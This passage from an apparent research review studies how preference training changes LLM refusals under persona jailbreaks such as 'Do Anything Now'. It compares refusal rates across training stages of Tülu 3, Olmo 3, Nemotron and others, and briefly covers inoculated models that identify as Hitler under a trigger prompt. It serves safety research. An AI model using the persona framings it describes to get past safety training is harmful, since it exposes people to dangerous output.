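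For each prompt, they checked which of the two answers the reward model scored higher. Their "jailbreak rate" is the share of prompts where the harmful answer scored higher. The researchers didn't train a chatbot, so this rate measures what RLHF would reward, not how often a finished chatbot would comply. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

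| Reward model | Training comparisons | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

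The first three rows support the competing objectives account. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons would have rewarded the jailbroken answer about half the time, and adding harmlessness comparisons halved that rate. Training only on harmlessness comparisons reduced it to nearly zero, but left the reward model no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. As with Anthropic's 2022 models, the direction of the effect depended on which comparisons were used.

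The 187 prompts probably include many role-play templates, because the OpenAI models often answered those and Claude refused them. The researchers don't give separate results for role-play, so the rates can't be read as rates for role-play alone.

The combined model still prefers the jailbroken answer a quarter of the time because of how standard preference learning ranks answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it uses a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores an answer by its average chance of beating another answer in a comparison. Suppose there are ten possible answers to a prompt, and half the comparisons judge helpfulness and half harmlessness. A jailbroken answer beats all nine others on helpfulness and two of the nine on harmlessness, for an average of 61%. A flat refusal beats none on helpfulness and all nine on harmlessness, for an average of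 50%, so the jailbroken answer ranks higher. Its score would be the same whether it were mildly rude or extremely dangerous, because the rule counts only how many answers it beats.

An appendix to the paper explains that, in Anthropic's original data, the prompts themselves show which standard applies, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to cause harm and most in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests. Reward models trained on both halves learned to tell the prompts apart and score each by the appropriate standard. To bring out the conflict between the two standards, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so the 25.1% comes from a conflict they deliberately strengthened.

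This detail may matter more for role-play than the main result. It is some evidence, although from a different model, for Anthropic's 2022 guess that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data first sorts a conversation into one kind or the other. A reward model that sorts correctly has little conflict to resolve on plain prompts. If it missorts a harmful request inside a story, the outcome looks like helpfulness overriding harmlessness, but the failure is closer to mismatched generalization because the model didn't recognise the request as harmful.

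### Risk-averse scoring

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range is wide where the training comparisons disagree. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer. In the categorical version, it spreads probability over ten fixed scores.

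Risk-averse optimization then judges an answer by the bottom of its range, at the score that it would exceed 99% of the time. For the mean-and-variance version this is about

$$\mu - 2.33\,\sigma$$

Suppose a jailbroken answer has an average score of 2 with a spread of 2, and a refusal has an average of 1 with a spread of 0.5. The jailbroken answer has the higher average, but the refusal has the higher cautious score, at about −0.2 compared with about −2.7. People who judged helpfulness liked the jailbroken answer, while people who judged harmlessness didn't, and the method penalizes the answer for that disagreement.

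The reward models detected the disagreement without information about which standard each comparison used. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with only helpfulness data, 77% with only harmlessness data, and 53% with both.

Risk-averse scoring cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The standard model's 25.1% is a fairer baseline, because both distributional models did worse than that without risk-averse scoring. The standard model preferred 47 of the 187 jailbroken answers, and the best risk-averse model preferred 25. This is a clear improvement, but on a small test. It also depends on labelers disagreeing about the answer. If they all judge a villain's monologue as fiction, its range of scores will be narrow and risk-averse scoring won't lower its score.

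### The KL penalty as a source of the problem

Objectives can also compete through the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the reference model. Wei and colleagues name this penalty as one reason that the trade-off between safety and pretraining is inherent. The case for E-RLHF, a 2024 variant of RLHF, is that the reference model learned from text that includes harmful material, so it often continues harmful prompts harmfully. Staying close to the reference model is sensible when the aim is to be helpful, but on harmful prompts the penalty pulls the new model towards the answers that training should remove.

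E-RLHF keeps the penalty but changes what it compares. For a harmful prompt $x$, the developer writes a safer version $x_s$, for instance by adding a request for a responsible answer. The model in training still sees $x$, but the penalty now measures its distance from the reference model's answers to $x_s$. The ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

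In the earlier example, the reference model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model scores refusal 2 points above compliance. With $\beta = 1$, ordinary RLHF raises the refusal rate to 65%. E-RLHF raises it to 97% if the reference model would refuse the safer version of the prompt 80% of the time. If the reward model scores refusal and compliance equally, as it might for a well-told story, the refusal rate stays at 20% under ordinary RLHF and rises to 80% under E-RLHF.

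The last figure assumes that the developer has recognised the story as harmful and written a safer version of it. If the developer misses a framed request, the ordinary penalty applies, with the usual result. But models trained this way resisted a range of jailbreaks better while keeping their general performance, which suggests that the penalty contributes to the problem.

The KL penalty may not be the main reason that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that safety-trained models differ from their base models almost only in those tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this without the KL penalty. Once a model has written the start of a refusal, it can already predict the rest easily, so the later tokens produce very little learning signal. If this is right, changing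 the penalty would leave the model about as exposed to any framing that gets it past the first few words, as a persona with a fixed way of speaking can.

Other training methods try to extend the change from the base model through the whole answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents one for models that reason before they answer, and measures the KL divergence from the base model at each token position. The divergence stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. Like E-RLHF, the method lets a model move far from its starting point on harmful prompts and keeps it close on others, so its protection would extend to a harmful request in a story only if the model handles the request as a safety prompt.

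## Tülu 3 and Nemotron: refusals before and after preference training

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 and published a copy of each model from every stage of training, along with the training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports how these copies performed on six safety tests. Preference training with DPO lowered the 8B model's refusals by 4 percentage points on direct requests and 19 points on persona prompts. The 70B model's refusals fell by 1 point on direct requests and 25 points on persona prompts.

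The same tests covered Nemotron 70B, which Nvidia made by giving Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further RLHF for helpfulness. Nemotron refused direct requests about as often as the original but refused persona prompts less than half as often. This is the clearest case so far of extra preference training making a model easier to exploit through role-play.

### What each stage taught about safety

Tülu 3's SFT data had 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983 (12%) concerned safety or other requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. One source was WildJailbreak, the training set of plain and disguised requests released with *WildTeaming at Scale*. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety data out, the 8B model's average over the six tests fell from 93.1% to 74.7%, while its other skills barely changed. Tülu 3 therefore seems to have learned most of what it knows about refusing disguised requests from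 imitation, before any preference training.

The DPO stage used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Ai2 drew these from a larger pool of prompts, about 15% of which came from the same safety sources. For each prompt, it collected answers from several models, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harmlessness. The answer with the highest average became the better one of the pair, and Ai2 picked the worse one at random from those with lower averages.

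A judge that follows these criteria literally has reason to mark a refusal down. The instruction-following guideline assigns the lowest score to an answer that doesn't address the task. The honesty guideline counts a refusal as a sign of uncertainty and assigns it 3 out of 5, though the judge is instructed to skip this rating for creative writing. GPT-4o has its own safety training and may have preferred refusals to plainly harmful answers anyway, but the criteria didn't require this. The choice of judge made little difference to safety. Average safety scores fell between 61.6% and 62.8% when the team compared GPT-4o with four other models on a smaller set of 10,000 prompts.

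The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a number of paragraphs. None were about safety. (Rounder figures for the recipe, of a million preference pairs and 10,000 verifiable prompts, overstate the second stage and understate the third.)

Any fall in refusals after SFT is therefore weak evidence against harmlessness training. It shows what happened when training for other goals followed it.

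### Scores on the six tests

The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better. On most tests, the score is the share of harmful prompts the model refused. XSTest and WildJailbreakTest also contain harmless prompts, which the model should answer.

| Test | Prompts | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: final | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: final |
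|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 direct requests | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Do Anything Now | 300 persona prompts | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 attack methods | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,210 disguised prompts, 210 of them harmless | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
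| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts, 45% of them adversarial | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe lookalikes | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| Average | | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

Scores on the persona test fell furthest at both sizes. XSTest scores improved, probably because the models answered more of the safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. As Ai2 intended, DPO also raised the 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, from 12.4% to 33.5%. For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Lambert and colleagues give only the average safety score, which fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, then rose to 86.7%.

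Almost half of WildGuardTest is adversarial, yet its scores hardly moved, so disguise alone doesn't explain which scores fell. Its companion training set was part of the SFT data, so these disguises were probably familiar to the model. Ai2 took more care to keep the persona test unfamiliar, removing training examples that matched its prompts. Before the removal, more than half of those prompts overlapped heavily with WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 40% overlapped with the WildGuard training set. DPO may have mostly reduced refusals that depended on generalizing beyond the SFT examples, but Ai2 didn't test this.

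The small fall in refusals of direct requests was also uneven across types of request. After DPO, the 8B model failed to refuse 18 of the 321 HarmBench requests, up from 5. Eight of the 18 were for misinformation, and the final model failed to refuse 11 such requests. Requests for misinformation are often writing tasks, such as a persuasive article for a false claim, so even some direct requests resemble the creative work that helpfulness training rewards.

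### The framing gap in percentage points and in log-odds

"Do Anything Now" is a family of jailbreaks that users shared online. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes them as prompts that instruct a model to adopt an unconstrained persona, free from ethical guidelines. The test combines such templates with harmful requests from HarmBench, so its scores are reasonably comparable with the HarmBench scores, though the 300 prompts are a sample and may contain a different mix of topics. Like the templates that Wei and colleagues tested, these also contain more than a persona.

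After DPO, the framing gap in percentage points more than doubled at 8B and grew more than fivefold at 70B. The results look different in log-odds, which the table also shows for both refusal rates.

| Model | Gap in points | Direct, log-odds | Persona, log-odds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 10.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 8B after DPO | 24.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 8B final | 32.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
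| 70B after SFT | 5.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 70B after DPO | 28.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 70B final | 30.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The log-odds of a refusal rate $p$ is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Percentages squeeze together near 100, and log-odds spread them out again. Taking 1.2 off the log-odds of a 98.4% refusal rate lowers it to about 95%, while taking the same amount off 88.3% lowers it to about 69%. The second fall is five times as large in points, though the underlying change is the same.

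There is a theoretical reason to care about this scale. If a prompt has only two possible answers, refusing and complying, the exact solution that RLHF and DPO share can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(\text{comply}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply}\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,\text{refuse})-r(x,\text{comply})}{\beta}$$

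Training shifts the log-odds of refusal by an amount that depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers. If preference data penalized refusals equally on plain and persona prompts, both log-odds would fall by the same amount. The gap in percentage points would still widen because the model was less likely to refuse persona prompts to begin with. The formula applies only roughly to the test results, since it describes probabilities for a single prompt, while the tests count refusals across many prompts with one answer each.

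At 8B, DPO lowered the log-odds of refusal by 1.3 for direct requests and 1.2 for persona prompts. This looks like a general loss of refusal that happened to show up mostly under persona prompts. At 70B, DPO lowered them by 0.6 and 1.9, respectively, which suggests that it weakened refusals of persona prompts in particular.

The way Ai2 built the preference pairs may explain the fall. If all the sampled models refuse a prompt, every pair compares one refusal with another, and the model learns little from DPO about whether to refuse. If one complies, the judge's criteria favour its response. The pool of 22 outside models included several older ones, such as Falcon 7B, which were presumably more likely to comply under a persona than when asked outright. Persona prompts would then produce more pairs that reward compliance. The 70B mix also contained 82,783 WildChat prompts that the 8B mix lacked,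 and WildChat contained many persona jailbreaks before it was cleaned. This would fit the larger fall at 70B, but the two models differed in size as well as in training pairs, so size could also explain the difference.

### How much of this could be chance

With about 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for a score near 70% and 3 or 4 points for a score near 90%. At both sizes, DPO changes the persona scores and widens the gap, measured in points, by far more than these margins.

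The log-odds comparison is much less certain, because it depends on the few direct requests that the models failed to refuse. At 70B, there were four for the SFT model and seven for the DPO model. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the extra fall for persona prompts at 70B is 1.3 with a margin of about 1.3, so it is at the edge of what chance could produce. At 8B, the difference is −0.1 with a margin of 1.1. The true margins may be narrower, since each stage was tested on the same prompts, or wider, since many of the 300 prompts probably share a template. We can't tell from this test alone whether the two sizes really behaved differently.

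Out of 300 persona prompts, the number that the 8B model didn't refuse rose from 35 after SFT to 91 after DPO and 114 at the end of training. For the 70B model, it rose from 19 to 93 to 97. This absolute increase matters for misuse because an attacker benefits from the extra answers whether or not the training affected persona prompts specifically.

The reinforcement learning stage is harder to interpret. The 8B model lost another 7.7 points on personas, with a margin of error of about 7.6, while its direct refusals did not change. The 70B model lost only 1.3 points. Its KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1 throughout the run, so this stage hardly changed it.

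### A harmless performance counts as a failure

This evaluation used WildGuard only to detect refusals, so a harmless in-character reply counted as a failure. DPO trains a model to give answers that a judge finds engaging and responsive, so it could well have increased harmless in-character replies along with harmful ones. Dangerous answers under personas may therefore have risen much less than refusals fell.

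This problem affects the direct requests less, because a model that doesn't refuse a plain harmful request has fewer harmless ways to respond, though it can still misunderstand the request or answer a safer version of it. The framing gap in refusals therefore probably overstates the framing gap in harm. To settle this, someone would need to score the same persona answers for harmful content, which is possible because the models are public.

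### Nemotron and the original Llama

Lambert and colleagues note that Nemotron is the only model in their 70B comparison that started from another finished chat model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For its training they cite *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia's work on preference data for reward models. Comparing Nemotron with Llama is therefore another before-and-after test of RLHF, applied here to a model that had already been fully post-trained.

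The table gives the refusal rates for both, along with the other companies' models.

| Model | Direct requests refused | Persona prompts refused | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 80.6% | 80.0% | 0.6 points |
| Nemotron 70B | 84.4% | 36.3% | 48.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 86.3% | 93.3% | −7.0 points |
| Hermes 3 70B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82.8% | 45.0% | 37.8 points |
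| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 84.1% | 61.7% | 22.4 points |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 53.4% | 16.0% | 37.4 points |

Nvidia's extra training lowered the persona score from 80.0% to 36.3%, while the direct score rose by 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Switching to log-odds removed the effect for the 8B Tülu model, but it doesn't here. In log-odds, direct refusals rose by 0.3 and persona refusals fell by 1.9, and the difference between these changes is four times its margin of error.

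The other tests show the same split. Nemotron did better than Llama on XSTest (92.0% against 87.1%) and WildGuardTest (84.9% against 81.3%). It did worse on JailbreakTrigger (60.5% against 71.0%) and slightly worse on WildJailbreakTest (56.1% against 59.2%).

Nemotron's score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, fell from 88.0% to 79.9%, so better instruction-following, including following the instruction to play a character, does not easily explain this. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.4% to 66.1%. Nvidia's training seems to have made the model give answers that people and AI judges like, and such a model may be more willing to play a role fully without being more obedient in general. This is a guess from a few scores. The caution about harmless performances also applies here, perhaps more strongly than to Tülu 3.

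Nemotron is a single model, and the comparison can't show which part of Nvidia's training made it more vulnerable to personas. But it shows that a persona weakness can return after the original developer has mostly fixed it. Ai2's case is less extreme because its model began with stronger refusals. Even the final 8B Tülu model refused more persona prompts than Meta's own 8B chat model.

### Why Qwen refused more under personas

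Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B refused 93.3% of persona prompts and 86.3% of direct requests, so putting a harmful request in a persona template made it less likely to succeed. The difference is larger than the margin of error, so large framing gaps aren't inevitable in finished chat models.

The most likely explanation is that Qwen had learned to recognise the templates. Some HarmBench requests, such as those for copyrighted text, don't look very dangerous when asked plainly, but wrapping them in a well-known jailbreak reveals the user's intent. Claude v1.3 seems to have reacted to templates similarly. If this is right, Qwen's score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar persona.

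The smaller Qwen model refused only 61.7% of persona prompts, far fewer than the larger one, though their direct scores were almost the same. The two Llama models' direct scores also barely differ, but the smaller model refused 45.0% of persona prompts and the larger one 80.0%. In Tülu 3, the 70B model finished only about 6 points ahead of the 8B model. DPO had erased its advantage, and the gap reopened when reinforcement learning lowered the 8B score further. The comparison doesn't include the Qwen or Llama models at intermediate stages of training, so it can't show whether preference training strengthened or weakened their resistance to personas.

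### The same stages in Olmo 3

Ai2 again reported scores for each training stage for its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers two 7B models: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ai2 reported the persona scores below.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the same stages on plain requests from two public sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave real help with the harmful request, so a harmless reply didn't count as a failure.

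| Model and measure | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: persona prompts refused | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% |
| Instruct: harmful help, SORRY-Bench | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Instruct: harmful help, AILuminate | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Think: persona prompts refused | 19.3% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Think: harmful help, SORRY-Bench | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Think: harmful help, AILuminate | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% |

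The plain and persona measures use different prompts and criteria, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a framing gap, but the directions of their changes can be compared. For Instruct, DPO lowered the log-odds of refusing a persona prompt by 0.6. It lowered the log-odds of a safe answer to a plain request by 0.6 on SORRY-Bench and 0.7 on AILuminate. As with the 8B Tülu model, this looks like a general loss of caution. Latif and colleagues judged the help the model gave, so the loss on plain requests was not just a change in how it phrased its answers.

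Reinforcement learning then lowered Instruct's persona score by 7.7 points, the same drop as for Tülu 3 8B, while the plain results moved little and in opposite directions. One such drop could be chance, but two of the same size make a real effect more likely. In both cases, the reinforcement learning wasn't preference training in the usual sense. Tülu 3's rewarded correct mathematics and following constraints. For tasks without a checkable answer, Olmo 3's used an AI judge whose instructions mention helpfulness, relevance and creativity but not harmlessness.

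But learning to obey constraints doesn't always make a model less safe. Ai2 also applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, training separate copies on different kinds of task. Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave harmful help on 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 10.3% for the copy trained on instruction-following and 55.7% for the copy trained on general chat. These were plain prompts without role-play framing, and the same training may have a different effect on a model that has already learned to refuse.

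Think is the exception to the pattern of falling persona scores. Its SFT data included about 90,000 safety prompts, 41,100 of them from WildJailbreak, but these made up only about 3% of the filtered data, compared with 12% for Tülu 3. After SFT, it refused fewer than one in five persona prompts, though it gave harmful help on only 9% to 14% of plain requests. DPO then left the persona score almost unchanged. It was much lighter than Instruct's DPO, with 150,000 pairs instead of 260,000 and a learning rate about a twelfth as high. Think was therefore already vulnerable to personas before preference training, and the final model was, if anything, slightly more resistant.

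## Changing only the training objective, the data or the random seed

Ai2's checkpoints show how refusals changed from stage to stage, but each stage changed both the data and the method, and Ai2 released only one run of each. Three 2026 studies change fewer things at a time: the training objective, the random seed or part of the data. None of them measures role-play before and after extra preference training. They are useful mainly for showing what else can cause a similar change and how large a change can be by chance.

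### Six objectives, four harmless tasks

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training objective affects this. The study fine-tuned five finished chat models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Training used LoRA, which changes only small added matrices, and ran for 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The study then tested the models on harmful requests in five wrappers, including a "Do Anything Now" persona and a simpler role-play prompt.

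The comparison covered six objectives: SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty, ORPO, inoculation prompting, and conditional fine-tuning, which marks training prompts with a safe or unsafe label.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one step. Vennemeyer and colleagues write its loss as

$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

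The first term makes the model imitate the better answer $y_w$, and the second makes that answer more probable than the worse one, $y_l$. Because $\lambda$ was set to 0.05, the imitation term dominated. The original method compares the odds of the two answers instead of their probabilities.

Inoculation prompting is SFT on data that contain an unwanted trait, with an instruction added to the training prompts that asks for the trait. The aim is for the model to learn to show the trait when asked and less at other times. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction must describe the trait. When the data contained insecure code, an instruction that mentioned insecure code protected the model against wider misbehavior, but a similarly worded placebo didn't. Vennemeyer and colleagues added requests for faults such as logical fallacies to half of their prompts. They don't mention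 changing the answers to include those faults, so their models may have learned to ignore such requests instead.

They report that the six objectives left models about equally vulnerable after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but that vulnerability differed by objective from about 200,000 tokens onward. Attack success then rose most steeply with SFT and DPO and was lowest with ORPO. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the objectives ranked in the same order under the "Do Anything Now" persona.

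Their own summary table gives weaker support. It shows attack success for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all five wrappers and all training budgets.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
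| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

On GSM8K, SFT had the second-lowest rate and the KL penalty had the highest, although the paper describes the KL penalty as limiting vulnerability. The margins of error are 1.0 to 1.6 points, so ORPO's lead over DPO is probably real, while its lead over SFT is borderline. On the other three tasks, the margins are 1.7 to 1.9 points and no two objectives differ by more than 1.6. The table contradicts the paper's statement that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable across tasks. It doesn't refute the claim about large budgets, because averaging over budgets would dilute a difference that appears only late in training.

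ORPO's advantage on GSM8K may not come only from its objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, which gave these two methods safety information that SFT lacked. The ORPO model also learned less mathematics. At 800,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% of the problems and 8.7% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. It may have changed less overall and therefore lost less of its original safety training. The DPO result is also hard to apply elsewhere, because the DPO loss printed in the paper omits the reference model. If Vennemeyer and colleagues trained with that loss, nothing kept the model close to its starting point, as the reference model does in standard DPO.

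The choice of test might matter as much as the training objective. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama 8B model fine-tuned on GSM8K that was less harmful than the original model on one set of requests and more harmful on another.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave their models questions that test for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting chose more answers that fit those traits, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no measurable change. The KL penalty still had the highest attack success on GSM8K, so a model can keep its default character and be easier to jailbreak than models whose character changed.

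### Inoculation can leave a trait behind a prompt

Inoculation prompting provides one of the clearest examples of training that moves an unwanted behavior into a particular framing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) covers models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Some were inoculated with a training instruction to answer personal questions as a famous person of the 20th century might. Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler. With the training instruction, they did so 90% of the time, and close paraphrases also brought the behavior back. Without a system prompt, they gave misaligned answers to other questions 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. Under some prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%.

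*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behavior when it produces internal activations closer to those produced by the training instruction. Similarity in wording predicts recovery less well.

This result shows that a test can miss the problem entirely if it doesn't use the right framing, which here meant asking the model to speak as someone else. But the training was SFT on data with a known bad trait, so the result doesn't show that preference training has the same effect.

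### DPO and ORPO on safety data

Preference training can also protect against personas when the preference pairs concern safety. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO with several ways of steering a model's internal activations. DPO had the lowest attack success under a persona template, both before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data, although that fine-tuning raised attack success the most for DPO in absolute terms. The paper also varied the number of training pairs for a 1.5B Qwen model, and DPO improved steadily with more pairs. This is close to a test of more preference training on harmlessness data, but it used an attack that discourages refusals instead of the persona template.

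ORPO looks even stronger in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026). The paper trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using SFT or ORPO. It then tested the models on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts in seven forms, including persona and role-play prompts.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks: SFT | WildJailbreak attacks: ORPO | Seven forms: SFT | Seven forms: ORPO | Harmless prompts refused: SFT | Harmless prompts refused: ORPO |
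|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 21.8% | 34.3% | 1.2% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2% | 3.4% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% | 18.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

The ORPO models resisted attacks better than the SFT models without refusing more harmless prompts, so over-refusal can't explain their lead, but the training data can. The paper says it held the data fixed, yet the SFT models trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety collection, while the ORPO models trained on 11,179 prompts matched from that collection. The ORPO models therefore seem to have had nearly three times as many safety examples, along with examples of bad answers to avoid.

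These results are compatible with Tülu 3 losing persona refusals under DPO, because the preference pairs used to get these results marked the safer answer as better, while Tülu 3's judge didn't rate harmlessness.

### 150 models and their different weaknesses

Two models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five copies of a small Llama model, fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different random seeds, had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

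Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, extended this kind of test to pretraining. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, made from 25 mixtures of pretraining text with three random seeds each. They trained each base model twice with the same SFT and DPO, based on Tülu 3's recipe, but with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then ran each model 20 times on each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and counted refusals with the WildGuard classifier.

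For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues checked whether the same prompts tended to work on both. They correlated the two models' non-refusal rates on each prompt, adjusting for the noise from taking only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Best template is the same |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
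| Neither | 0.779 | |

The last column covers 91 human-written jailbreak templates. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25% of comparisons with a model trained on the same data in another run.

The seed mattered little. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the correlation between the two runs was only 0.844. Tiny differences in how processors do arithmetic apparently grow during training until the model has its own set of weaknesses.

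A finding that preference training made a model exploitable by one persona template could therefore be an accident of a single run. The average non-refusal rate over many prompts is more stable. Across these models, its standard deviation was 2.1 percentage points between post-training seeds and 2.7 between pretraining runs.

The changes Ai2 found after DPO are much larger than this. Chang and colleagues also tested three released checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, which came between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, as a reference.

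| OLMo 2 1B | Plain harmful requests refused | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 85.3% | 75.2% | 55.7% |
| After DPO | 77.2% | 61.3% | 69.3% |
| Final | 77.2% | 57.2% | 70.0% |

DPO lowered refusals of jailbreak prompts by 13.9 points, which an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain. In log-odds, refusals fell by 0.6 for jailbreak prompts and 0.5 for undisguised harmful prompts, which again looks like a general loss of refusal rather than a special weakness to disguises. Part of the change was useful, since the model also answered more harmless prompts.

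In the same study, people labelled a sample of answers from the 150 models and found that only about half of those the classifier, WildGuard, had counted as non-refusals really were. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 52.8% to 27.8%. WildGuard also produced Tülu 3's persona scores. It may do better on the clearer prose of larger models, but if it misses fewer refusals of plain requests than of framed ones, it exaggerates the framing gap.

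### Replacing the safety data

To see what the safety data contributed, Chang and colleagues retrained some of their models after replacing all 110,800 safety examples in the SFT data with the same number from other public collections. The number of refusals of harmful prompts stayed the same, as did the rest of the SFT data and the DPO stage.

With the new safety data, the average non-refusal rate fell from about 49% to 25%, although it had been expected to rise. The change also affected which prompts worked, much more among WildJailbreak's prompts than among the human-written templates. Two models from one pretraining run, one trained with the old safety data and one with the new, had a correlation of 0.390 on WildJailbreak's prompts and 0.821 on the templates. With the same safety data, the correlation had been above 0.98 on both.

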